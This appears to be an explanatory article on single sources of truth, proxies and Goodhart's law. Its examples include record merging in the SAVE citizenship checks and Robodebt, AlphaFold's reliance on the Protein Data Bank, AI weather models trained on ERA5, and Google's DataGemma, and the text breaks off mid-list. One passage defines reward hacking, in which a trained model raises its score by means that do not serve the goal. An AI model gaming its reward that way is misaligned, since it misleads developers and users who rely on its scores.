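# Single sources of truth for AI and the validity of benchmark scores and other proxies

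## What counts as a source of truth, a proxy and a benchmark

A single source of truth is an arrangement in which an organisation keeps and corrects each piece of data in one place, and everyone else reads it from there. A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of something they cannot measure directly. Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on both. Developers train AI models on datasets that they treat as correct, connect the models to reference databases to look up answers, and grade them against lists of right answers. They also compare models by their scores on standard tests, using the scores as proxies for qualities such as reasoning ability or usefulness.

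At each of these points, somebody has decided to treat a record or a number as if it were the thing it represents. This is often reasonable, and nobody could run a hospital or choose between two models without doing it. How reasonable it is depends on where the record or number came from and how people use it. Most of the terms for discussing this come from data management, testing and economics, and this section explains them using an ordinary school as an example.

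### Where an organisation keeps its facts

Suppose a school stores each pupil's date of birth in the admissions database, the exam office's spreadsheet and the nurse's files. When a parent reports a mistake, a clerk has to correct all three copies and will sometimes forget one. Under a single source of truth, the admissions database holds the only copy that anyone may edit. The other offices keep either a pointer, which fetches the date from the database when someone needs it, or a read-only copy that the software refreshes from the database. Designers of electronic health records want the same arrangement for patients' identities, because an outdated duplicate can lead to a medical error.

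Few organisations fully manage this. A business buys separate software for sales, accounting and warehousing, and each product has its own customer table, which the buyer cannot easily remove. The usual remedy is master data management, in which a central hub receives updates from all the systems, applies rules to choose between conflicting values, and sends the chosen value back.

That chosen value is the golden record, the version of an entry that the organisation treats as valid. A system of record is the authoritative system for a particular piece of data. One organisation can have several. The school might treat the admissions database as authoritative for dates of birth and the exam board's system as authoritative for grades.

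The "single version of the truth", unlike the single source of truth, concerns reporting. It is an ideal from data warehousing, the practice of copying data from many systems into one store for analysis. No data originates in the warehouse, and the copies are not usually used to correct the systems they came from. The head teacher's and the governors' reports will therefore show the same number of pupils, even if the nurse's files still contain a different number. Practitioners use all these terms loosely, and some apply "golden copy" to a whole dataset.

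### Agreement and correctness

These arrangements guarantee that users agree, but not that the record is correct. If a clerk mistypes a date of birth in the admissions database, the exam office and the nurse both receive the wrong date, and nobody has a different one to check it against.

Stock-exchange data is a purer case. A database of trading messages needs them in a definite order, and several orders may fit the incoming data equally well. The builders pick one of these arbitrarily, and every later analysis uses it, though another might have produced different results. Users have good reason to want one fixed order because they need to work together, but fixing an order doesn't make it more accurate than the others.

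Agreement can also hide errors. Suppose an education authority has records on 10,000 pupils, and its clerks mistype one date in a hundred. If one clerk enters each date once, about 100 dates will be wrong, and nothing in the data shows which ones. If two clerks enter every date separately and make independent mistakes, about 198 pupils (10,000 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99) will have one right date and one wrong one, and comparing the two entries finds every such mismatch. Only about one pupil (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01) will have two wrong dates.

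Double entry takes twice the labour, and someone has to settle the 198 disputes, but the authority learns where its errors are. A single source instead makes errors easier to correct, because once somebody finds an error, one correction reaches everyone. Double entry depends on the clerks working from independent evidence, because two clerks who copy from the same smudged form will make the same mistake, and comparing their entries won't reveal it.

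Some questions also have no single answer to store. The answer to "How many pupils does the school have?" depends on whether the person asking means pupils on the roll or pupils who attended this week. People also differ in what they need from a source. A researcher may prefer to wait for carefully vetted data, while a military unit in the field wants the latest credible report. Where people disagree about the truth, a shared database can still record who holds which view. Two seminaries of different religions could share library entries of the form "religion X teaches this", though they could never agree on an entry about what God is like. Choosing one authority in such cases may be necessary to get work done, but it does not establish who was right.

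### Ground truth, goals and proxies

Suppose the pupils sit a mathematics exam. The goal is what people want from the teaching, such as pupils being able to use mathematics in later study and at work. Examiners cannot observe that in an exam hall, so they try to measure mathematical ability instead. This is the construct, the abstract property that a test is meant to measure. They cannot observe ability directly either, so they use a mark out of 100 as the proxy.

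Ground truth is the set of reference answers that people grade against or, in AI, also train a model on, whether or not those answers are correct. In a school exam, this is the mark scheme. A label is the answer recorded as correct for one example, such as "question 7: 42" in the mark scheme or the word "cat" attached to a photograph in a training set. If the mark scheme is wrong and the answer to question 7 is really 41, then 42 is still the ground truth for that exam, and a pupil who writes 41 loses the mark. The term is unfortunate because it suggests that somebody has checked that the answers are correct.

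A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The exam paper and its marking rules together make up a benchmark. Two schools that set the same questions are using different benchmarks if only one of them gives credit for correct working with a wrong result, so they should not compare their averages.

Two further terms describe how good a proxy is. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it names. A mathematics exam full of long word problems may partly measure reading, which would lower its construct validity. Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as passing the first year of an engineering degree. The same exam might still have fairly high criterion validity for engineering, since engineers also have to read.

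Either kind of validity can fail when a pupil has seen the exam beforehand. The equivalent in AI is contamination, where a model's training data includes test questions or answers.

People who work with a proxy every day tend to forget that it is a proxy. Accounting researchers call this surrogation, and their usual example is a manager who comes to believe that a customer survey score *is* customer satisfaction. The mistake does little harm while the proxy and the goal rise and fall together, but they may stop doing so once someone tries to raise the proxy.

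### Goodhart's law

The usual name for that problem, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the quantity of money in the economy to help them control inflation, because certain measures of money had moved steadily with national income and hence with inflation. Britain changed its system of monetary management in 1971, and the economist Charles Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience of operating it "troublesome and at times unhappy". That chapter reprints a paper from a July 1975 conference in Sydney hosted by the Reserve Bank of Australia, which lists the paper as the first to refer to what became Goodhart's law. In its original form the law holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

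Goodhart later wrote in *Goodhart's law*, published online in 2018, that he had meant the sentence as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis. By 1975 the relationships between money and income had broken down in many countries. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could account for some of this, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target.

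That has more than one possible explanation. People and banks change their behaviour when the authorities start to control something, and Goodhart added that the authorities have an incentive to show that they have met their targets. But each country had also picked the measure with the steadiest record so far, and some of that steadiness may have been luck that would not have lasted anyway. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) later distinguished several ways in which a metric can fail under heavy optimisation.

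The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea by considering social indicators such as crime rates and test scores. He probably did so earlier, since versions of his idea go back to 1969. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, Campbell (1979) wrote that the more people use an indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

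One of Campbell's anecdotes comes from Texarkana, in the United States, where private contractors taught schoolchildren who had fallen behind. The contractors' pay depended on how much each child's test score rose, and they taught the answers to specific questions from the final test. When an outside evaluator exposed this, they replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test. Campbell thought such tests could be valuable indicators of achievement when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value when the scores become the goal of the teaching.

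The wording most people quote is more recent than either. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), about the auditing of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was restating Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Her example was again an exam. The more students expect to get an upper second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes one student from another.

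Strathern's sentence is the most memorable of these and the least cautious. Goodhart wrote of a tendency, and Campbell of a pressure that grows with use. Campbell also named indicators that seemed fairly resistant to distortion, among them the US cost-of-living index, even though it already played a regular part in political decisions. "Goodhart's law" is therefore best understood as the claim that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people or systems optimise it, not as a rule that every measure fails as soon as it becomes a target. How much value it loses, and how soon, varies from case to case.

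### From the world to the number

These concepts fit together as a chain that starts with the world and ends with somebody trying to raise a number.

| Link | At the school | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| World | What pupils know and can do | The facts, people and events that a model has to deal with |
| Record | Registers, coursework, exam scripts | Documents, photographs, measurements, database entries |
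| Merged dataset | A pupil database that combines several offices' files | A training set or reference database that combines many sources |
| Label | The mark scheme's answer to each question | The recorded right answer for each example |
| Score | The pupil's mark | The model's result on a benchmark |
| Decision | A university offers a place | A company releases a model, or a customer buys it |
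| Optimisation | Teachers and pupils work to raise the mark | Developers train and select models to raise the result |

Not every case has all the links. Experts sometimes write a benchmark's questions and answers from scratch, without merging any records first. The order still matters, because people at each link mostly accept what they receive without checking it. The examiner does not rework the mark scheme's sums, and the admissions tutor does not re-mark the script. An error early in the chain can therefore reach the decision without anyone rechecking it.

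Unlike the other links, optimisation can change everything above it. In AI the optimiser is often a training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts a model in whatever direction raises its score. Reward hacking occurs when the model raises its reward or score by means that do not serve the goal. People did similar things long before AI models existed.

Campbell drew one example from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's research on American police departments, some of which the authorities judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Some officers did not record citizens' complaints, or recorded them only after solving the crime. Burglars could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed that many confessed to crimes they had not committed. The pressure to raise the clearance rate had altered the records used to calculate it. Campbell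 pointed out that unrecorded complaints were hard to detect because nobody kept an independent record to compare with the police files.

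## How separate records are merged into one, and what the merging gets wrong

Unlike those police departments, governments and companies often have several offices that keep records of the same people for different reasons, and the records disagree. To combine them, someone has to match the entries for each person, convert the fields to common definitions, choose a value wherever entries conflict, and repeat the work as the originals change. Any of these steps can put a wrong value into the merged dataset, even if every original entry was correct when it was recorded.

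### Finding the records that belong together

Matching is easy when both files carry the same unique number for each person. Often one file lacks the number or holds only part of it, so the software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses instead. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the classic method in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). For each field, it uses the probability m that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person, and the probability u that it agrees when they belong to different people. Agreement on the field adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's score, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative.

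Suppose surnames agree in 95% of pairs of records that belong to the same person, and differ in the rest because of typing errors or name changes. If one person in 100 is called Smith, agreement on "Smith" adds log₂(0.95/0.01), or about 6.6, to the pair's score. Agreement on a surname that one person in 100,000 has adds about 16.5. The software accepts pairs that score above an upper threshold, rejects pairs below a lower one and leaves the rest to a clerk. Thresholds that are too high leave one person with two records, while thresholds that are too low merge two people into one record.

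Partial numbers make the second mistake more likely. In a country of 300 million people, about 30,000 share any given last four digits of the Social Security number, the nine-digit number the US government uses to identify workers and benefit claimants. If birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years (about 29,200 days), roughly one of those 30,000 people will also share a given date of birth. A search on four digits and a birth date will therefore often find a stranger as well as the right person, and only the name can separate them. Names are also unreliable. Two former Social Security officials told ProPublica in 2025 that different files may spell or list a name differently, and one of them worried about confusing a citizen called Jane Smith with a noncitizen of the same name.

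Loose matching can greatly inflate counts of problem records. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the contractor Cyber Ninjas matched voter registrations to commercial data without a consistent unique identifier and alleged 34,278 problem records. County officials reviewed each one and agreed that 37 were problems, according to a commentary from the Cato Institute (2026).

### Giving the fields one meaning

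Even when two records are correctly matched to the same person, their fields may have different definitions. In 2024 Alabama looked for noncitizens by comparing its voter roll with a list of people to whom the Department of Homeland Security had issued noncitizen identification numbers. Such a number shows that a person was once a noncitizen, which is also true of immigrants who have since become citizens. The state made 3,251 voters inactive and later acknowledged that at least 2,074 of them were eligible, according to *The SAVE tool, explained*, a guide from the voting-rights group Protect Democracy. This could have happened even if the software had matched every person correctly, because the state treated anyone who had ever held a noncitizen number as a current noncitizen.

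### Choosing between conflicting values

When two matched records disagree, the merge needs a rule for which value to keep. Keeping the latest value fails when a clerk retypes an old form, because the old value then gets today's date. Keeping the value from the most trusted source requires ranking the sources, but the same office may have accurate addresses and inaccurate birth dates. A majority vote gives reliable and unreliable sources equal weight. Truth-discovery algorithms try to improve on these rules by estimating each source's reliability from the data and weighting its entries accordingly.

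Here is one round of a simple version, on three registers that record the birth years of four people.

| Person | Register A | Register B | Register C | Result of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1971 | 1971 | 1917 | 1971 |
| Ben | 1984 | 1984 | 1984 | 1984 |
| Cara | 1990 | 1992 | 1990 | 1990 |
| Dev | 1965 | 1966 | 1956 | Three-way tie |

The algorithm starts by giving every register a weight of 1, which settles Ana, Ben and Cara by majority. It then resets each register's weight to the share of settled cases in which that register had the winning value. Register A had it in all three cases and gets 1, while B and C each had it in two and get 0.67. When the algorithm recounts Dev's entries with these weights, 1965 has a weight of 1 and each of the others has 0.67, so 1965 goes into the merged record. Another round keeps A at 1 and lowers B and C to 0.5 each. No choice changes,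 so the algorithm stops.

The algorithm inferred Dev's birth year from register A's track record on three other people, and nobody has checked his birth certificate. This inference is reasonable if A is about equally reliable for everyone, but not if A is very reliable for people born in the country and unreliable for immigrants, and Dev is an immigrant.

Copying does more damage. If the clerks behind register C had simply copied B, both would have 1992 for Cara and 1966 for Dev, and would outvote A on both. A's weight would fall to 0.5, while B and C would rise to 1. Even if A were right about everybody, the next round would trust it less. More elaborate algorithms look for signs of copying and discount the copies. Most also assume that there is a single right answer, which is fine for a birth year but not for nationality, since a person can have two. (AI developers face a similar problem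 when human labellers disagree.)

To keep the merged record current, its maintainers must fetch the original files again at intervals. Corrections must also reach the originals, because the next refresh can restore an error that was fixed only in the merged copy.

### Pooling federal records to find noncitizen voters

A large test of record merging came in 2025, when the Trump administration expanded the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE) to check whether people who register to vote are citizens. Noncitizens may not vote in federal elections, but states typically ask people who register to attest that they are citizens, not to prove it. SAVE is a 40-year-old system for checking whether immigrants qualify for public benefits, run by US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), a branch of DHS. The American Immigration Council's *Systematic Alien Verification for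 Entitlements (SAVE)* (2026) points out that SAVE queries other federal databases, rather than being a database of citizens, and so inherits their errors.

Before the overhaul, an election office needed a voter's DHS identification number to search SAVE, which voters don't give when they register, and had to pay for searches one at a time. In May 2025 DHS connected SAVE to the Social Security Administration's master file, which covers most Americans, and let states upload whole voter rolls for free. USCIS and the Department of Government Efficiency called the result "a single, reliable source" for checking citizenship nationwide, in an announcement quoted in the Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025).

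A federal ruling on the overhaul, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), sets out the order of the lookup:

1. The election office uploads each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number.
2. SAVE searches the Social Security file, which returns whether the details match, a citizenship code, a death indicator and, where it has one, a DHS number.
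3. If the file lists the voter as a citizen or as dead, or if the match is inconclusive, the automatic search ends.
4. If the file suggests a noncitizen and a DHS number is available, SAVE queries further federal systems, and staff review the responses.
5. If the file suggests a noncitizen and no DHS number is available, the search ends with a request for that number. The state must supply it, which it usually can't, or ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

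This ranks the sources by which identifying numbers states hold, not by the quality of the data. Some of the most accurate citizenship records belong to DHS, but SAVE could search them only with a DHS number. A USCIS employee explained this to Missouri officials who had asked why a voter's result had changed, according to an investigation of the system's introduction by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune.

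The Social Security file lags behind changes in citizenship because immigrants often get a Social Security number to work years before they naturalise, and they don't have to report their new status until they ask for a replacement card or claim a benefit. Putterman (2026) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that the agency also began recording citizenship only about 40 years ago, so the file is incomplete for older people. Another known gap is children who become citizens through their parents. Anthony Nel, a Texan born in South Africa, became a citizen that way as a teenager and had a US passport. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* reported in December 2025 that his county cancelled his voter registration after he did not answer a letter within 30 days.

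An out-of-date file does much less harm when SAVE is confirming citizens. People rarely give up US citizenship, so an old entry listing someone as a citizen is nearly always still right, whereas an entry listing someone as a noncitizen becomes wrong the day that person is naturalised. By late August 2025, according to a government document that ProPublica described, SAVE had identified 96.3% of the voters it checked as citizens, 0.5% as dead and 0.04% as noncitizens. It could not find the other 3.1% or needed more information about them.

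### What the clerks found

In November 2025 Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, Missouri, received a list of 74 voters whom SAVE had flagged as potential noncitizens. The second person on the list had registered at his naturalisation ceremony with help from one of her staff, whose initials were on his form. Missouri told counties to bar flagged voters from voting while it checked the results. In January it sent revised lists. Boone County's fell from 74 names to 33, and St. Louis County's from 691 to 133. The state did not say why it had revised the lists, but USCIS had attributed one voter's changed result to passport data that DHS obtained between the two searches.

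Texas checked all of its more than 18 million registered voters and flagged 2,724 as possible noncitizens. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune surveyed the 177 counties with flagged voters and got data from 97 that had checked driver's licence records or written to the voters. More than 5% of those flagged proved to be citizens. That is a minimum, because the data don't distinguish citizens who never opened the letter from noncitizens who ignored it. In Denton County, officials got clear answers about 26 of 84 flagged voters. Twelve were citizens, and 14 had marked on their forms that they were not citizens, but election staff had registered them anyway. The citizenship of the other 58 was unresolved, so between 14% and 83% of the county's flags were wrong.

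Figures also depend on what counts as proof of citizenship. In Travis County, which includes Austin, SAVE flagged 97 voters. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune reported that 11 of them had proved their citizenship to the state's driver's licence agency. NPR reported that a quarter had registered through that agency, which is supposed to ask for proof, and The Washington Times (2026) gave the county's figure as 65. Calculating an error rate for SAVE requires choosing another record to treat as correct.

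USCIS defends SAVE as an aid to states, not a final decision. Brian Broderick, who leads its verification division, accepted that the system can't always find the latest information on people born abroad, but said it was up to states to decide what to do when it could not confirm citizenship. State agreements do require further checks before officials act on a flag, and the agency told PolitiFact that staff manually check for inconsistencies when SAVE flags people who say they are citizens. (A DHS privacy assessment from October 2025 had stated that searches by Social Security number do not allow the system's second and third review steps.)

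The defence fairly describes what a flag means, but it works as a safeguard only if states do the checks. There was evidence years earlier that users of SAVE often don't. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied the older, benefits-only system and found that most agencies did not complete the extra steps when SAVE prompted them to verify an applicant further (GAO, 2017). Missouri suspended voters before checking. Texas told counties to investigate but gave them little guidance, and many only sent letters.

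On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan struck down the expanded SAVE system because pooling the data broke privacy and Social Security law. She cited a warning in internal DHS documents that inaccurate Social Security data "could cause incomplete or false results". On 25 September the Supreme Court let the system resume for the time being, over three dissents, as NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reported. By the government's count, SAVE had by then verified more than 65 million voters and flagged 28,635.

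In December the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study of the system. *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026) reports that the system flagged about 0.018% of the voters checked as possible noncitizens, and that 22% of those flagged turned out to be citizens. The researchers thought the true share was probably higher.

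### How a nearly perfect register gives mostly wrong flags

USCIS reported to Congress that its staff verified records correctly in 98% of manual reviews in 2025, down from 99% the year before. That figure covers only manual reviews, and even a far higher accuracy across a whole register would not show how many of its flags are right.

Suppose a register lists 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are ineligible. The check catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the other 999,900, which is about 100 people. Officials therefore receive a list of about 195 names, and about 100 of those people, or 51%, are eligible. The check is still right for 99.99% of the register because it misclassifies only about 105 people.

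In general, if a fraction p of people are ineligible, the check catches a fraction s of them and it wrongly flags a fraction f of everyone else, the share of wrong flags is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp].

The result depends heavily on p. With the same check, fewer than 10% of the flags would be wrong if 1,000 people were ineligible instead of 100, and more than 90% would be wrong if only 10 were. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (2025) noted that audits have found very few noncitizens among registered voters. That puts SAVE at the low end of this range, where a larger share of the flags is wrong.

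The think tank's December figures show the same pattern. If 0.018% of voters are flagged and 22% of the flags are wrong, SAVE wrongly flags about 1 voter in 25,000. That rate is lower than in the invented example, but more than a fifth of the flagged voters are still citizens. The two rates are easy to confuse. Nissenbaum (2026) wrote in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, an article for the election news site Votebeat, that SAVE "misidentified at least one in five American voters as noncitizens". One in five is the share of flagged voters who were misidentified, which is about 5,000 times the share of all checked voters who were.

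The number of people flagged by record matching is hard to interpret without an error rate. According to NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026), President Trump said in August 2026 that a Census Bureau analysis of more than 128 million voter records proved that over 24,000 noncitizens had voted illegally. If the matching had wrongly flagged 1 person in 10,000, about 12,800 of those names would be errors.

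Checking the flagged names against a second source helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first's. If the second source clears 90% of the wrongly flagged people in the example and confirms 95% of the ineligible ones, the list shrinks to about 100 names, of which only 10 are wrong. Iowa made a similar check in 2024. Votebeat (2025) reported that the state's first lists of suspected noncitizens came from incomplete state data, and that the numbers dropped sharply once officials compared them with federal immigration records. The final count was 277 registered noncitizens among nearly 2.3 million voters.

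### Annual incomes and fortnightly benefits

SAVE went wrong mostly because one of its sources was out of date. Australia's Robodebt scheme produced false debts even when both sets of records it combined were accurate and current, because one gave income by the year and the other by the fortnight.

Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the earnings people reported to the benefits agency with the totals employers reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not supply payslips to explain why, the system spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit from that average.

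Suppose someone earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13, during which she claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. Averaging her $26,000 annual income over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight. In this simplified example, the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. She was entitled to the full $600 while she had no earnings, so she owes nothing. But on the averaged figure she appears entitled to only $200, so the system calculates an overpayment of $400 in each of 13 fortnights and a debt of $5,200.

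The averaging also understates her income by $1,000 in every fortnight she worked, but she drew no benefit then, so those errors don't offset the others. An even split is accurate only for people with steady pay, but the government applied it to people who had claimed benefits for part of a year, often because their pay was not steady.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about $751 million of it. As with SAVE, the calculation was only part of the problem, because the government also treated the result as correct unless the person could disprove it. Doing so meant finding payslips that were sometimes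 years old.

Both systems used rules written by people rather than a learned model. A model that trained on the averaged incomes, or looked up citizenship in the merged records, would use the same wrong values, and a figure of $1,000 does not show that it is the average of $2,000 and zero.

### How far to consolidate

People who have followed these cases disagree about whether to merge records at all. Supporters of a single source for every use can point to SAVE, which improved when passport data cleared citizens whom Social Security data had flagged. This suggests that the system had too few sources. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who supports the checks, wants the government to link tax records as well and to press more states to share theirs. She compares SAVE with E-Verify, the USCIS system that employers use to check new workers. E-Verify once had a high error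 rate, and the government now reports that it wrongly flags fewer than 2 in 1,000 applicants. The Iowa result also supports this side.

Others hold that data are fit only for the purpose they were collected for. "You can't repurpose old data that way," said Nik Sus, a lawyer for challengers of the expanded system. American privacy law contains a version of this idea. It generally bars agencies from disclosing personal records without consent, but one exception allows uses compatible with the original purpose. The idea also has a practical case behind it. The Social Security Administration could tolerate outdated citizenship codes because it could update them when somebody claimed a benefit, and immigrants had no reason to think an old code would affect their right to vote. But applied strictly, the principle would also rule out using the passport records that cleared many people, because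 the State Department did not collect those to check voters either.

A third position comes from business. In *What's Your Data Strategy?* (2017), Leandro DalleMule and Thomas Davenport argue for one authoritative source for each piece of data and several versions of the information that people derive from it. In their example, a marketing department counts spending on television advertisements when they air, because it wants to know whether they worked, and a finance department counts it when the company pays the invoices. The monthly totals differ, but both are right as long as both departments start from the same underlying records and use known definitions.

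This position fits both cases best. An annual income figure suits a tax assessment but not a fortnightly benefit. The Bipartisan Policy Center similarly judged that SAVE performs poorly as "the sole arbiter" of citizenship but is useful as a first screen. Keeping several versions takes work, because somebody has to record what each value means, when it was true and which decisions it can support. The court's list of fields that Social Security returns to SAVE includes a citizenship code but no date for it, so a clerk cannot tell whether the code is a month or thirty years old.

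## What AI models gain and inherit from a single reference source

Developers can train an AI model on a reference source or let it look things up there while it answers. A trained model keeps whatever errors the source had at the time of training, while one that looks things up gets corrections as soon as someone makes them, if it finds and uses the right entry.

### Protein structures

The best case for training on one source comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1971 researchers have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that now holds more than 200,000 structures.

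The archive's rules make its entries unusually easy to check. Journals generally won't publish a structure unless the researchers deposit the position of every atom they located, and since 2008 the archive has also required the measurements behind structures from X-ray crystallography, the most common method. Software checks whether each structure is physically plausible (two atoms can't occupy the same space) and whether it fits the measurements. Crystallographers also set aside a small share of their measurements while they build a structure, then test the finished structure against that share. Each entry has a public validation report. The archive may accept an entry with a poor report, but anyone training a model can read the report and exclude the entry.

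Prediction methods face a separate test. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a competition called CASP have collected proteins whose structures experimenters have solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. Entrants receive only the amino-acid sequences. The main score takes the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the experimental position, and averages the four percentages. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to an experiment. AlphaFold 2 could not have memorised the answers, because they were not in the archive. (It also learned from large databases of protein sequences, but the archive was its only source of experimentally determined shapes.)

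CASP is much less useful for detecting gaps in the archive, because its answers come from the same experimental methods. A protein that nobody can crystallise or image is missing from both the training data and the test. Proteins embedded in cell membranes are hard to study and make up a much smaller share of the archive than of the human body's proteins. Flexible stretches of protein appear blurred or not at all in the measurements, so researchers often leave them out of the structure.

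AlphaFold's predictions reflect these gaps. When DeepMind ran the model on nearly all human proteins in 2021, experimental structures covered 17% of their amino acids, and AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58%. That is a large gain, and AlphaFold's confidence scores were low for most of the rest. Many of those low-confidence stretches probably have no fixed shape to predict.

The confidence scores are less useful for proteins that switch between two shapes. Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues reported in 2024 that versions of AlphaFold found both shapes for 35% of the switching proteins that were probably in their training data, but for only one of seven that were not. This suggests that some of the successes came from memorised training data. The study also found that the confidence scores tended to favour the wrong candidates.

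In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues checked AlphaFold's predictions more directly, by comparing them with electron density maps derived from the measurements instead of with the archive's finished structures. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the archive's structures. The archive's structures were bound to do better because researchers had fitted them to the same measurements. But a prediction that closely resembles the archive's entry can still miss details that an experiment would show.

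### Weather models and the reanalysis

An entry in the protein archive is an interpretation of measurements from one experiment. AI weather models are usually trained on data that are less direct. ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), provides estimates of the state of the atmosphere on a global grid for every hour since 1940. It is a reanalysis, which means that software takes a short forecast from a physical model of the atmosphere and adjusts it towards observations from satellites, balloons, ships and weather stations. The estimates stay close to the observations near a dense network of stations but depend more on the physical model over a remote mountain range.

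Developers like ERA5 because it has no gaps and covers decades in one format. Most AI weather models train on it, according to *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), and they now match or beat the best physics-based systems. But they also learn its mistakes. According to *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), such analyses have known biases in rainfall and surface temperature.

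A score against ERA5 cannot reveal these biases, because a forecast's error at a weather station has two parts:

forecast − station = (forecast − ERA5) + (ERA5 − station)

If the two parts of the error are unrelated and each averages zero, their mean squares add. A model with a typical error of 1.0°C against ERA5, where ERA5's own typical error at the station is 1.5°C, has a typical error at the station of √(1.0² + 1.5²), or 1.8°C. Halving the model's error against ERA5 reduces its error at the station by only 12%, to 1.6°C. Some of the remaining error arises because a station measures one spot, while ERA5 gives one value for a grid cell about 30 kilometres across.

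WeatherNext 3, a Google model from September 2026, trains on ERA5, on the analyses that ECMWF makes for its daily forecasts, and on direct observations. Measured against those daily analyses, its upper-atmosphere forecasts were roughly 5% better than its predecessor's. Rasp and colleagues also tested it at airport weather stations held out of training. One of its temperature outputs was trained on the analyses and another on station readings, and the second had substantially smaller errors at these stations. At short range, the station-trained output's error was up to 30% below the previous model's and 40% below that of ECMWF's physical forecast. This output also uses more detailed elevation information, so the choice of training data may not explain the whole difference.

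For rain, the size of the improvement depended heavily on the reference. Rasp and colleagues found that, at short range, the model's main rainfall output cut errors by up to 60% against a satellite product, up to 30% against American ground radar and up to 10% against rain gauges. The satellite product was one of the model's training targets, so it was not an independent check. The gauge test also used 24-hour totals, while the other two used six-hour totals. A second rainfall output, which learned to predict that satellite product, was more accurate than the main one against the satellite product but less accurate against radar.

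Some developers have therefore stopped using reanalyses. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes ECMWF's GraphDOP, which learns only from observations, and *DAWP* (2025) presents a system that forecasts satellite observations directly. A model that takes in raw observations still depends on a reanalysis if it is trained to reproduce one. The system in *HealDA* (2026), for example, takes in observations but is trained to match ERA5.

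Global models that learn only from observations have so far lagged well behind physical forecasts, according to Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*. Their system, ObsCast, covers one region at a time and does better. One part learns from station readings to fill in a fine grid, and another learns to forecast that grid. Over the United States, ObsCast had smaller errors than three operational physical forecasts for most near-surface quantities up to 18 hours ahead, although the best of the three predicted temperature slightly better beyond 14 hours. ObsCast was weak along the Canadian border, where it lacked information about weather arriving from outside its region.

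ObsCast still needs a reference grid, and builds its own. Zhao and colleagues found that every forecast they tested, including ObsCast's, had larger errors against stations than against that grid. They expected this, since a grid smooths out local fluctuations. Their grid has the advantage of coming from observations alone, without a physical model's biases.

Observations also have gaps. Rasp and colleagues noticed strong biases in WeatherNext 3's station output in places with few instruments, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They greatly reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations, with readings from ERA5 or ECMWF's daily analyses, and errors at the real stations they had held back did not increase. For much of the planet, a reanalysis is still the best available estimate, and there are few instruments there to measure its error.

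### Looking up statistics: Google's experiments of 2024

Training is a poor way to give a language model statistics, because there are too many to memorise and agencies keep revising them. Google's public repository, Data Commons, merges figures from the United Nations, census bureaus, health agencies and others into one database of more than 250 billion data points. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways of connecting this database to Google's language models, and the resulting models were released as DataGemma.

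In retrieval interleaved generation, the model looks up each figure as it writes:

1. Gemma, a small Google model with extra training on about 400 examples, drafts an answer. Next to each statistic it writes a question in plain English that would retrieve the same figure.
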